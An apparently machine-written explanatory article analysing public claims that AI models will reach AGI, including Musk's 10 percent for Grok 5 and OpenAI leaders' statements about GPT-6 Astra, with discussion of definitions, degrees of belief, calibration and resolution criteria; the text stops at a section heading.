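# Claimed probabilities that an AI model will reach AGI: how developers arrive at them and why they are hard to verify

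## What it means to give a chance that a model is AGI

On October 18, 2025, Elon Musk posted on X that the probability of Grok 5, a model then in development at his company xAI, achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "now at 10% and rising". TeslaMagz's *Elon Musk says grok 5 has a 10% chance of achieving AGI* reproduces the post. AGI means an AI system about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work, though there is no agreed definition or test. Several companies have made AGI their goal, and their leaders often talk in public about how likely it is, how soon it will come, or how much progress they have made toward it. Whether Musk's estimate can be treated like a weather forecast or a bookmaker's odds depends on what AGI means, what kind of statement he made, and what could show it to be right or wrong.

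### The term AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a University of Maryland paper on how molecular manufacturing and AI might upset the military balance. He meant machines that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind, such as managing a mine or planning a battle. The machines did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, came up with the same phrase independently in 2002 and popularized it with his former boss Ben Goertzel.

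Gubrud's definition combines the machine's size and speed, its abilities, and its usefulness as a replacement for workers. A system may not meet all of these criteria at once. Gubrud doubted that there would be a moment when AI equaled people, and thought it would more likely develop "through varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence". If a system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, somebody has to choose the threshold, the level of performance at which a model counts as AGI under a given definition.

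Current definitions of AGI differ in what they measure as well as in how strict they are. Google DeepMind defines it by ability, as a system with all the cognitive capacities of the human brain. OpenAI defines it by economic value, as a system that can do most economically valuable mental work. Both definitions appear in 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI by profit. A model could meet any one of these definitions without meeting the others.

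### Three kinds of statement

Musk's 10 percent is a model claim, which is a stated probability that one named model will be AGI. A date forecast is a stated probability that AGI will exist by a given date, regardless of which model it is or who builds it. A progress fraction is an estimate of how much of the way to AGI has been covered, such as the "70-80 percent there" given by OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Press coverage often conflates the three, which is easy to do because all are expressed as percentages.

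An estimate of how far the field has come toward AGI differs from the probability that a particular model will be AGI. Someone who thinks the field is 80 percent of the way there may expect the last fifth to take a year, or may suspect that no known method will ever cover it. The 80 percent figure is therefore compatible with either a 1 percent or a 99 percent chance that the next model will be AGI. Such a figure also requires a scale from zero to AGI in steps of equal difficulty, which nobody has.

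The chance that a particular model becomes AGI by some date cannot be higher than the chance that AGI exists by that date, as long as both use the same definition of AGI. If Grok 5 becomes AGI before the end of 2028, for example, then AGI exists by the end of 2028. But a person can be nearly certain that AGI will exist by then and still give any particular model only a 5 percent chance, because many companies will release many models before that date.

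Legg has kept the same forecast for an unusually long time. In a 2011 interview on the blogging site LessWrong, he gave a 50 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would exist by 2028. He told TIME that the estimate dated back more than two decades, to when he read Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to 凤凰网, Legg, by then chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, still gave the same estimate in September 2026.

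Legg still gives a 50 percent chance by 2028, but the wording of the event has changed from "human-level machine intelligence" in his 2011 forecast to "minimal AGI" now. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he uses the new term for an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects "full AGI" three to six years after that, and it would cover the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as new scientific theories or symphonies. "Human-level machine intelligence" could mean either.

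The same lab's most recent forecast comes from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and head. In October 2026 he told Ben Cohen of The Wall Street Journal that AGI could be two to three years away, which means roughly 2028 or 2029 (interview summarized in InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ*, 2026). Earlier in 2026 his window had been three to five years, but Kanchwala notes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that other outlets cite different earlier figures, so it is unclear how fast his forecast has moved.

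Hassabis gave no probability when he said "two to three years." He could have meant either the middle of a wide range of guesses or that AGI was nearly certain by the end of 2029. If 2029 ends without AGI, only the second forecast will have been proven wrong.

Hassabis and Legg, two founders of the same lab, both give dates around 2028, but they probably mean different things by AGI. For Hassabis, AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. Kanchwala describes a test Hassabis has proposed, the "Einstein Test", in which a system is trained only on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. That standard is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI. On Legg's schedule, if minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI follows between 2031 and 2034, two to six years later than Hassabis expects something similar.

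Press coverage can add to the confusion. *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article, reports on an interview that OpenAI's chief executive gave to the German newspaper Die Welt. Altman said he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no "extraordinarily capable models" able to do things that people cannot. This forecast gives a date but no numerical probability, and it predicts a weaker event than the headline does, since a machine can do some things people cannot without surpassing human intelligence overall. The article also reports Altman saying that he can easily imagine AI doing "30% to 40% of the tasks" in today's economy. That percentage is a share of work, though a hurried reader could mistake it for a probability or a measure of progress toward AGI. Fortune first ran the piece in September 2025 and published an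 updated version nine months later, a significant gap for a forecast that includes the words "in another couple of years".

### Probability as a degree of belief

Musk's 10 percent chance that Grok 5 will reach AGI has to be a degree of belief, meaning a number for how strongly he expects it. A probability can also describe a frequency, as with a roulette wheel, where each number comes up about equally often over thousands of spins. Grok 5 is a single case, so there is no frequency for the 10 percent to describe.

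Bets are the usual way to give such a number a meaning. Suppose a ticket pays 10 dollars if Grok 5 is AGI and nothing otherwise. Someone who believes the chance is exactly 10 percent should consider 1 dollar a fair price and be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price. Someone who would buy at 1 dollar but never sell believes the chance is higher than 10 percent, even if they publicly state a different number.

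Two people can look at the same evidence and hold different degrees of belief without either making a mistake in arithmetic. But the chances each person gives to something happening and not happening must add up to 100 percent, so Musk's post also implied a 90 percent chance that Grok 5 would not be AGI.

Another rule is that a degree of belief should already include whatever its holder expects to learn. Suppose a forecaster thinks that next month's test results are equally likely to move the estimate to 20 percent or to leave it at 10. The right figure today is the average, 15 percent. Musk's "and rising" makes sense as a description of where his estimate had been. As a prediction, it would mean that 10 percent was too low on the day he posted it. Hassabis's remark to The Wall Street Journal, "I'm updating nearer and nearer", raises the same question of why, if he can see the trend in his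 own revisions, he doesn't move the forecast all the way now.

### Calibration and resolution criteria

A weather forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of rain tomorrow also states a degree of belief, but one that is much easier to check. The event has a definition, which in the United States is at least a hundredth of an inch of precipitation. The same question repeats every day, and somebody else reads the rain gauge, so the result does not depend on the forecaster's opinion.

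Because the forecaster estimates the chance of rain again and again, anyone with the records can check the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If the forecast was 10 percent on 200 days, rain should fall on about 20 of them. If the days are independent, any count from about 12 to 28 is unremarkable, but a count of 45 would be strong evidence that the real chance of rain on such days is higher than 10 percent. A single rainy day can't provide such evidence, because rain should follow a 10 percent forecast one time in ten.

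Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning may be perfectly calibrated, but that doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. Graders therefore also use measures such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

No developer has issued 200 claims about the chance that a model is AGI. The nearest thing to a track record comes from pooling many sorts of forecasts about AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) did this for 18 months of developments. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and so did Todd, whose own forecasts dated from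 March 2025. Those who overestimated progress were mostly company leaders, and only slightly, as developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

That is a reason not to dismiss every figure from an AI company's chief executive as hype, but it is hard to apply to Musk's 10 percent. Todd's rule of thumb is about how late developments arrived, so it can be used to extend a timetable by a factor of up to three. There is no similar correction for the probability that one model reaches AGI, a threshold whose definition is disputed.

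The hundredth of an inch and the rain gauge are the weather forecast's resolution criteria, the rules fixed in advance for what evidence settles whether a forecast came true and who decides. Legg has sketched similar criteria for AGI. According to The Decoder, a system would first have to pass a broad suite of cognitive tasks that people typically perform. Teams with access to every detail of the system would then search for weak points, and it would count as AGI only if they found none after months of looking. The search is a sensible addition because a model can do well on a known set of tasks and fail on closely related ones.

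The sketch is still incomplete as a set of resolution criteria. Someone has to choose the tasks and the teams, and decide how many months of searching are enough and how serious a weakness must be to count. Because the search takes months, a system that meets the standard in November 2028 would not be confirmed until 2029, and it is unclear whether a forecast of AGI "by 2028" would then have come true.

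### What a checkable model claim must fix

Outsiders can check a claim that a model will reach AGI only if the person making it specifies the model, the definition of AGI, the deadline, and who decides whether the model has met the definition.

One model name can refer to several different systems, because developers sell several sizes of a model under the same name, update it after release, and connect it to tools that let it do things it could not do alone. A claim about "Grok 5" might be false of the version first released but become true after an update half a year later.

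The definition has to include a threshold, because the forecast can depend heavily on it. Legg's dates for his two grades of AGI are years apart, though his view of the technology is the same for both. The deadline matters because a claim without one can never be proved wrong, since its author can always say that the next update will reach AGI. Even "by 2028" is ambiguous, as it may mean before that year begins or before it ends. In December 2026, those deadlines are about one year and two years away.

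The reception of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in 2026 suggests that even with a good definition of AGI, it matters who judges whether a model meets it. After Astra's release, Brockman declared that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived and cited Astra as the reason. Legg disagreed, 凤凰网 reported, because he thought Astra fell short even of OpenAI's own definition, which is less strict than DeepMind's. Wording such as "most economically valuable work" leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and each of the three had a stake in the answer. Brockman's company sells the model, Huang's sells the chips that such models run on, and Legg works for a competitor.

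With all four things specified, Musk's claim might be that the first version of Grok 5 xAI releases to the public has a 10 percent chance of passing, within six months of its release, a test that a named outside body has published beforehand and runs itself. Musk named the model but gave no definition, deadline or judge.

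## Elon Musk's 10 percent for Grok 5

Musk said Grok 5 might reach AGI a month before he gave a probability. On September 16, 2025, an X user called X Freeze shared a chart of results on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to test how well a model handles unfamiliar problems. The chart compared Grok 4, then xAI's newest model, with its competitors, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Thinks xAI Can Achieve AGI With Grok 5* (2025). Musk replied on September 17, "I now think @xAI has a chance of reaching AGI with @Grok 5," and added, "Never thought that before," as quoted in TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI*.

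This first statement could hardly turn out to be false, because any probability above zero is "a chance". The second sentence is more informative because it implies that Musk had given xAI's earlier models no real chance. The Independent quoted the post under the headline *Elon Musk says the next version of Grok will be AGI*, which left out the word "chance".

Musk then gave the 10 percent estimate on October 18. Teslarati's *Elon Musk* quotes it together with a separate post from the same period: "Grok 5 will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI." On November 14, at an investment conference held by Baron, Musk was more cautious again and spoke of a "non-zero" chance, though not a high one. Looking back a year later, the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 puts his estimate at the time of the conference at about 10 percent in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). The figure Musk had called "rising" was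 therefore apparently unchanged four weeks later.

Musk gave no number in his later answers about Grok 5 and AGI. In April 2026, after he had laid out a series of coming models, someone asked whether one of them would achieve AGI. He replied only "Grok 5", according to *Elon Musk Said 'Grok 5' When Asked About AGI*, by the software company MindStudio. ITPUB's *Musk Claims Grok 5 Is AGI as xAI Unveils Two Trillion‑Parameter Models* reports that he posted "Grok 5 is AGI", which is a different claim and a strange one to make about a model still in training. On September 14, 2026, another user asked how close the forthcoming Grok 4.8 was to AGI, and Musk answered that it would be Grok 5. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this exchange in *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026).

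These answers may be less certain than they sound. Someone who thinks Grok 5 has a 10 percent chance of being AGI and every earlier model has none could also reply "Grok 5" when asked which model it will be. Musk also sounded unsure elsewhere in the September exchange, where he said that Grok 4.9 might match OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable and that Grok 5 would "perhaps" surpass everything then available. If none of those other models is AGI, Grok 5 would have to surpass them to be AGI, so its chance of being AGI can't be higher than its chance of surpassing them.

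### Can 10 percent and "will be AGI" both be meant?

The two October posts do not contradict each other if read literally. "AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI" covers two outcomes. If Musk gave AGI a 10 percent chance and was sure that one of the two would happen, he gave a 90 percent chance to Grok 5 being indistinguishable from AGI without being AGI.

Whether a system can be indistinguishable from AGI without being AGI depends on the definition. Musk gave none in the October 18 post, but elsewhere he has described AGI as a system that can do anything a human with a computer can do. That definition covers only what the system can do, not how it works or whether it understands anything. If Grok 5 falls short, there is some task that a person at a computer can do and Grok 5 can't, and anyone who tries that task on Grok 5 can tell the difference. By Musk's own definition, then, a system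 indistinguishable from AGI is AGI, so he gave the same event a 10 percent chance in the first post and near certainty in the second.

The two posts are compatible if "indistinguishable" means, more loosely, that most people who chat with Grok 5 would not notice what it lacks. MindStudio reads the phrase roughly this way and compares it to Alan Turing's test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to work out which is which. A model could pass a short test of this kind and still be unable to run a small company's accounts for a month. On this reading, the second post is a claim about people's impressions, which a careful observer with enough time might not share.

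Suppose one ticket pays 10 dollars if Grok 5 is AGI, and another pays 10 dollars if it is AGI or indistinguishable from AGI. Based on the two posts, the first ticket is worth 1 dollar and the second nearly 10. For only the second to pay out, a judge must have evidence that Grok 5 is not AGI. But anyone with that evidence can distinguish Grok 5 from AGI, so the second ticket would not pay out either.

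The most likely explanation is that 10 percent was Musk's estimate and "will be AGI" was promotion. He returned to the cautious version a month later when speaking to investors.

### "Anything a human with a computer can do"

Musk's definition covers everything people do on a computer, such as writing software, editing films and preparing tax returns, but not physical work such as fixing a pipe or carrying a patient. It is easier to test than definitions that refer to the human brain, because an examiner can give a person and a model the same computer task and compare the results.

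It is less clear which human he has in mind, since no single person can do everything that people do with computers. If "a human" means a typical office worker, the threshold is close to what Shane Legg calls minimal AGI. If it means whichever human is best at each task, the system must match leading mathematicians, chip designers and composers, which is closer to Legg's full AGI. A 10 percent chance is a much weaker claim for the lower threshold than for the higher one.

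Musk also set an upper limit on AGI, describing it as not smarter than all humans and computers combined, which he said was probably "three to five years away". That timeline could refer either to AGI or to an intelligence that surpasses all humans and computers combined. The 10 percent estimate does not settle which he meant, because a forecaster whose central guess for AGI is four years from now could consistently give a model due in a few months a 10 percent chance of reaching it.

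His other forecasts favor the second reading. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029, and three to five years from October 2025 is late 2028 to late 2030. He also told The Economist that AI may "exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years", a remark that Bersin quotes and disagrees with in *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years*. So "three to five years" is best read as a forecast of when AI will reach something well beyond AGI.

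### Which model is Grok 5?

A claim about a model needs a fixed model to refer to, and Grok 5 has not been fixed. When Musk gave his 10 percent, training had begun only the month before, and xAI expected to release the model by the end of 2025. By the Baron conference, the release had moved to the first quarter of 2026. Musk said there that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4. He said it would handle text, images, video and sound, follow live video, build its own tools, and be the smartest AI by a clear margin on every measure.

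On April 8, 2026, Musk announced that xAI was training seven models at once in its Colossus 2 data center. The blogger alby13 (2026) lists them in *Hyper Scaling AI Large Language Models*: an image and video generator, two models with 1 trillion parameters, two with 1.5 trillion, one with 6 trillion and one with 10 trillion. MindStudio treats the two largest as variants of Grok 5. According to 新智元, Musk has not specified which of them will be called Grok 5.

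| When Musk or xAI spoke | Size of Grok 5 | Expected release |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | not given | by the end of 2025 |
| November 2025 | 6 trillion parameters | first quarter of 2026 |
| April 2026 | 6 or 10 trillion parameters | after Grok 4.5 |
| November 2026 | not given | perhaps January or February 2027 |

By then xAI belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) reports that SpaceX wrote in its filing for the sale that the next generation of Grok would have "multiple trillions of parameters" and bring a "step change in reasoning in depth and overall intelligence". "Multiple trillions" fits both candidates. A step change in intelligence is also much less than AGI, and companies choose their words more carefully in a securities filing than on X.

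Under the April plan, Grok 4.4 and 4.5 would come between Grok 4.3, which has half a trillion parameters, and Grok 5. Musk said that the first phase of training for the 10-trillion-parameter model would take about two months. Since then xAI has released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, and in early December 2026 it was still testing several versions of Grok 4.8, which has 2.5 trillion parameters. Grok 4.9 is also planned. The training plan for Grok 5 has changed too. On an August 4 earnings call, Musk said that SpaceX planned to train it on all the data the company had produced in 25 years, aiming to create the world's best AI engineer. In December he said that a team had spent six to eight months rewriting the training software from scratch in C and C++.

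Grok 5 is still unreleased. On November 10 a user asked Musk whether Grok 4.8 could beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Musk said no and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, but thought Grok 5 should be able to surpass it, perhaps in two or three months. A year earlier he had promised the smartest AI in the world on every measure.

It is therefore hard to know which model Musk's 10 percent referred to. If he meant the 6-trillion-parameter model due in early 2026, the claim can't be judged right or wrong, because xAI didn't release that model on schedule. If he meant whatever model xAI eventually calls Grok 5, the company can keep the claim open by delaying the release, and the model benefits from each extra month of research. The 10 percent Musk gave in October 2025 for a model a few months away is not comparable to 10 percent for a model arriving in 2027.

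xAI also decides which model to call Grok 5. Suppose it trains a large model, finds it disappointing and releases it as Grok 4.9, then does the same with the next, and keeps the name "Grok 5" for the first one that impresses its own staff. The chance that "Grok 5" is AGI would then be higher than the chance for any particular model now in training, because the weaker candidates would have been released under other names. There is no evidence that xAI is doing this deliberately, but a forecast about "Grok 5" doesn't rule it out, and there are now four version numbers between Grok 4.5 and Grok 5 that were not on the April plan.

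### What the estimate rested on

The clearest evidence behind Musk's change of mind is Grok 4's results on ARC-AGI, which he was replying to. According to TeslaMagz, Grok 4 scored 66.6 percent on the original test and 15.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version on which the previous best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had scored 8.6 percent. A larger configuration, Grok 4 Heavy, scored 44.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 2,500 difficult academic questions.

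Those were strong results for mid-2025, but they were for Grok 4, which Musk did not consider AGI. A score of 15.9 percent means that it failed about five tasks in six. Nearly doubling a rival's score shows that Grok 4 was ahead, but not how far it was from AGI. Deriving a probability for Grok 5 from these results would take three steps, none of which Musk took in public: estimating how much better Grok 5 will score, deciding which score counts as AGI, and estimating how likely a model with that score is to be equally good at everything else.

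People can also agree on what Grok 5 will be able to do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Himanshu Tyagi, a professor at the Indian Institute of Science and co-founder of the AI company Sentient, told TechRadar in 2025 that Grok 5 should be able to conduct complex research on the internet. "You can call that AGI," he said, but he doubted that it would solve new scientific problems soon. AI systems have since solved new problems in mathematics, though none of them was called Grok 5, and people still don't agree that AGI has arrived.

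In his announcements, Musk most often argues from the model's size. Larger models have tended to be better when data and computing power grow too, but xAI's own models show how loose the relationship is. Grok 4 had about 3 trillion parameters in July 2025, while the newer Grok 4.2, in public use in the spring of 2026, had half a trillion. Musk called it "just 0.5t" and said it lacked important training data. 新智元 cites another example, GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that runs some of its layers repeatedly. Zhipu, the Chinese company that built it, reported performance comparable to models with 2 to 3 trillion. Grok 5's 6 or 10 trillion parameters are therefore weak evidence of how capable it will be, especially as xAI has not published how many of them the model will use at a time or how much computation its training takes.

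xAI also has direct access to posts on X, which other companies have to license or scrape. MindStudio considers this a real advantage but doubts that social media posts are what a model needs to get better at memory or physical reasoning. Video from Tesla's cars might help with physical reasoning. R&D World, a trade publication, accepts that driving footage probably improves a model's spatial reasoning, but is less sure that this helps with the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, the test that prompted Musk's first statement. The SpaceX engineering records are better suited to Musk's stated goal for them, which is to build a very good AI engineer, but such a system could be useless at most other work.

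Computing power is xAI's least disputed advantage, though Grok does not get all of it. In April, ITPUB reported that Colossus 2 had 550,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX has since disclosed an agreement to supply Anthropic, one of Grok's main competitors, with computing power from about 325,000 chips.

Several of these reasons also came too late to explain the October 2025 figure. Musk announced the 10-trillion-parameter model six months after giving that figure, and the SpaceX data almost ten months after. About eleven months had passed when IT之家 reported that Grok 4.8 was training on the new C++ software. Musk has not given a new estimate. If the original was sound and all of these developments count in Grok 5's favor, the number should now be well above 10 percent, though it may have fallen if the delays and competitors' progress count against the model.

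He also did not show how he arrived at the earlier 10 percent estimate. He published no calculation with the October post, and ITPUB notes that no technical report accompanied the April statement either. With a published method, an outsider who thinks that data from X is worthless could remove that factor and recalculate the probability. Without one, people can only accept his estimate or substitute their own.

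### Musk's record with dates

Musk has been forecasting human-level AI for years, mostly with dates rather than percentages. In July 2020 he told The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. That period ended in July 2025, two months before he wrote that xAI had "a chance" of reaching AGI with its next model. In May 2022 he said he would be surprised if AGI did not exist by 2029, which prompted the AI critic Gary Marcus to offer him a bet. The 2029 forecast is still unresolved.

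In March 2024 Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The following month he again said this would probably happen in 2025, and within two years at most. Judging by his later forecasts, it did not happen in that time. In September 2026 the computer scientist François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, reposted his 2021 prediction that almost every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026) reports that Musk called this too conservative and told Chollet that AI would surpass humans in all fields by the end of 2027, or by 2028 at the latest.

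Surpassing people in every field is a somewhat higher bar than being smarter than any one person, so the newer forecast differs from the old one in more than its date. Still, the forecasts from early 2024 and late 2026 both put the event a year or two away. "Probably" allows for a miss, but a miss still worsens the forecaster's score. If the word meant 70 percent, the forecast for 2025 gets a Brier score of 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 percent.

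The release of Grok 5 is a better test of Musk's forecasting, because nobody disputes what a release is. In September 2025 he expected it within about three and a half months. If it appears in the middle of January 2027, at the early end of his latest estimate, it will have taken 16 months, more than four times as long. That is a larger error than the factor of up to three that Todd found for AI company leaders, even though Musk had more control over the date than almost anyone else. The delay is still weak evidence about the 10 percent, since someone can badly misjudge when a model will be finished and still be right about what it will be able to do.

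### "Super intelligence has arrived"

On November 22, 2026, Musk posted: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (Mark, 2026, *Elon Musk*). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and improves itself so quickly that people can no longer predict what comes next. Musk did not name a model, and xAI had not yet released Grok 5, so the post is not clearly a claim that xAI had reached its goal.

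*Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), on the forum Free Republic, relays an account in which Musk's post was a reply to the science communicator Liv Boeree. In the same account, Musk also wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's driving software. A forum post is weak evidence, but it fits with another exchange less than a week later, which RT, the Russian state broadcaster, reports in *Elon Musk coincide* (2026). The creator of a viral video about solved mathematical problems asked whether the singularity had come, and Musk answered "Yes". According to the video, mathematicians and machines have solved 333 such problems since 1880, 149 of them in 2026. Musk seems to have been commenting on AI as a whole, including his competitors' work.

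Musk was probably using "super intelligence" loosely, for systems that far outdo people at some things, such as proving theorems. The term is also now a brand, since xAI operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence. In the loose sense, the post is compatible with any probability that Grok 5 will be able to do everything a human with a computer can do, including the 10 percent he gave a year earlier. If he meant the term literally, then AI more capable than people already exists, his September forecast came true at least a year early, and Grok 5 can no longer be the first AGI.

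## OpenAI's statements about Astra

Before Grok 5 existed, Musk gave a probability that it would reach AGI. OpenAI's leaders were less precise about GPT-6 Astra, which the company released on September 3, 2026. In the months before the launch, they talked about how near AGI was or how much of the way to it they had covered. At the launch, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said he personally thought they had reached AGI.

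### Before the launch

Early in 2026 Sam Altman told Forbes that he and his colleagues "basically have built AGI". He later called this a "spiritual" statement, which leaves little to check. If he had meant it literally, outsiders could have asked to see what OpenAI's system could do.

That spring, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether he agreed with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had recently said that AGI already existed. Brockman answered that the technology was "very jagged", superhuman at writing code but still poor at some basic human tasks, so deciding what counts as AGI was not yet much of a science. When Kantrowitz took this to mean that OpenAI had not reached AGI yet, Brockman replied, "I'd say I'm basically like 70-80% there" (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*).

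Brockman's "I'm 70-80% there" is usually read as an estimate of progress toward AGI. But Kantrowitz had asked whether he agreed with Huang, and people also use that phrase to say they are mostly persuaded. On that reading, the figure is close to a probability, because it means Brockman was 70 to 80 percent confident that the systems of the time were already AGI. His next remark, that "we're quite close", supports the usual reading, as does his forecast of AGI "within the next couple of years".

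Brockman also told Kantrowitz that he expected AGI to still be jagged but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Musk's definition is the same except that it doesn't include the word "almost".

Brockman gave a similar figure during Musk's court case against OpenAI. According to *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*, a post from live coverage of the case, he said that the models were smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world", and that society was still working out how to integrate them. The two figures measure different things, because the missing part in the interview was a set of simple tasks that the models got wrong, not their connection to the world.

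*Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, 龙's Chinese summary of a podcast interview, reports that by July Altman thought AGI was very near and GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, was close to the threshold. In August he forecast that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system it would call AGI. Mark Chen, one of the company's research leaders, thought 20 percent of the way to AGI remained.

Altman's August forecast has a deadline, which most statements about AGI lack. But he predicted that OpenAI will *call* something AGI, and OpenAI decides whether to do that. Outsiders may not be able to examine the system, since it is internal. The company could make the forecast come true with a system that Shane Legg, for one, would not accept as AGI, or make it fail by avoiding the word.

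Chen's estimate is hard to reconcile with what Brockman said in September. OpenAI had already built Astra by early August and was holding it back for more safety testing. If Chen was including Astra, two leaders of the same company assessed the same model within about a month of each other, and one thought a fifth of the way to AGI remained while the other thought they had reached it. If Chen meant only released models, Astra would have had to cover the entire remaining fifth for both men to be right.

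### Why "80 percent there" is not a probability

If somebody built a scale of progress with AGI at 100 points, and the best current model scored 80, the chance that the next model would be AGI would be the chance that it gained at least 20 points.

Three forecasters agree that the field is 80 percent of the way to AGI, so the next model would have to gain at least 20 points to reach it. The first thinks the model could gain anything from 0 to 25 points, with every amount equally likely. The chance of gaining at least 20 is then 5 in 25, or 20 percent. The second expects a gain between 10 and 30 points and arrives at 50 percent. The third thinks that current methods are producing smaller and smaller gains, expects at most 15 points, and arrives at zero.

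Small differences in the fraction also change the probability a great deal. At 70 points, the bottom of Brockman's range, the next model needs a gain of 30, which the first forecaster considers impossible. At 80 points, the same forecaster gives it a one in five chance.

An estimate therefore also needs a view on how much one model adds, and OpenAI's experience shows that this can vary widely. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the releases around December 2025 took AI from doing about 20 percent of "your tasks" to about 80 percent. Those figures are shares of tasks and don't measure progress toward AGI. In the same interview he put AGI up to a couple of years away, so he was not extrapolating from them in a straight line, which would have predicted AGI with the next release.

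A model's probability of reaching AGI also depends on what the last 20 points consist of. If they are simple tasks that models still get wrong, a better model can close the gap. If they are the missing connections to the rest of the world that Brockman described in the court case, a better model may hardly help, because companies have to change their software, security rules and habits. Somebody who accepts the 80 percent and thinks missing connections explain the rest should give any particular model a low probability, however intelligent it is.

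### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Two days before the launch, Altman was the guest on the first episode of the journalist Alex Heath's podcast, which Sources' *Trailer* announced for September 1. He called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

Altman had not stopped using the term, though. At a preview for important customers, he said he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", and added, "That's a very AGI-like thing." Axios (2026) reported the remark on launch day. Outsiders can at least look for inventions, but this is a different standard from Brockman's, because a model could find a new theorem and still be unable to book a flight.

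At the launch briefing on September 3, Brockman made several statements of different strength:

- It was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and anyone who wanted to call Astra the first AGI would be reasonable to do so, as quoted by Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*.
- People looking back in a few years might date AGI to about this time, and "I think it might be about this model", as quoted by Fried (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.
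- "I think we're there", though he would leave readers to decide for themselves, in the words that Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, takes from The Washington Post.

He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

The first statement is about which opinions are reasonable, and two people with opposite opinions can both be reasonable. The second is a forecast, hedged with "might", of what people will think later. Only the third is a claim that AGI exists, and Brockman offered it as a personal belief.

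OpenAI itself did not make the claim. When a reporter asked whether the company was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman describing AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which echoes Altman's earlier retreat. OpenAI's written announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents Astra as the world's most intelligent model and describes what it can do with computers, code and mathematics. NDTV noted that the official documents contain no formal declaration of AGI.

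Siegler thought the briefing was flippant and predicted that "Welcome to the AGI era" would be in every headline. The president's remark brought OpenAI publicity, and the company also benefited because its documents contained no claims for which regulators, customers or rivals could hold it accountable.

Brockman may still have meant what he said. He singled out computer use as a particularly important part of what was new in Astra, and his standard for AGI in the spring had been the ability to do almost any intellectual task on a computer. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". Someone who no longer expects such a moment could sincerely conclude that a model has reached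 AGI after seeing it do the kind of work he had been waiting for.

OpenAI's own results only partly support that conclusion. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reported scores of 72.6 percent for Astra and 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol, which matters a lot to customers. But 72.6 percent falls short of "almost any" task, and a seven-point gain is small for a step from "70-80% there" to "there".

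### Huang's second announcement

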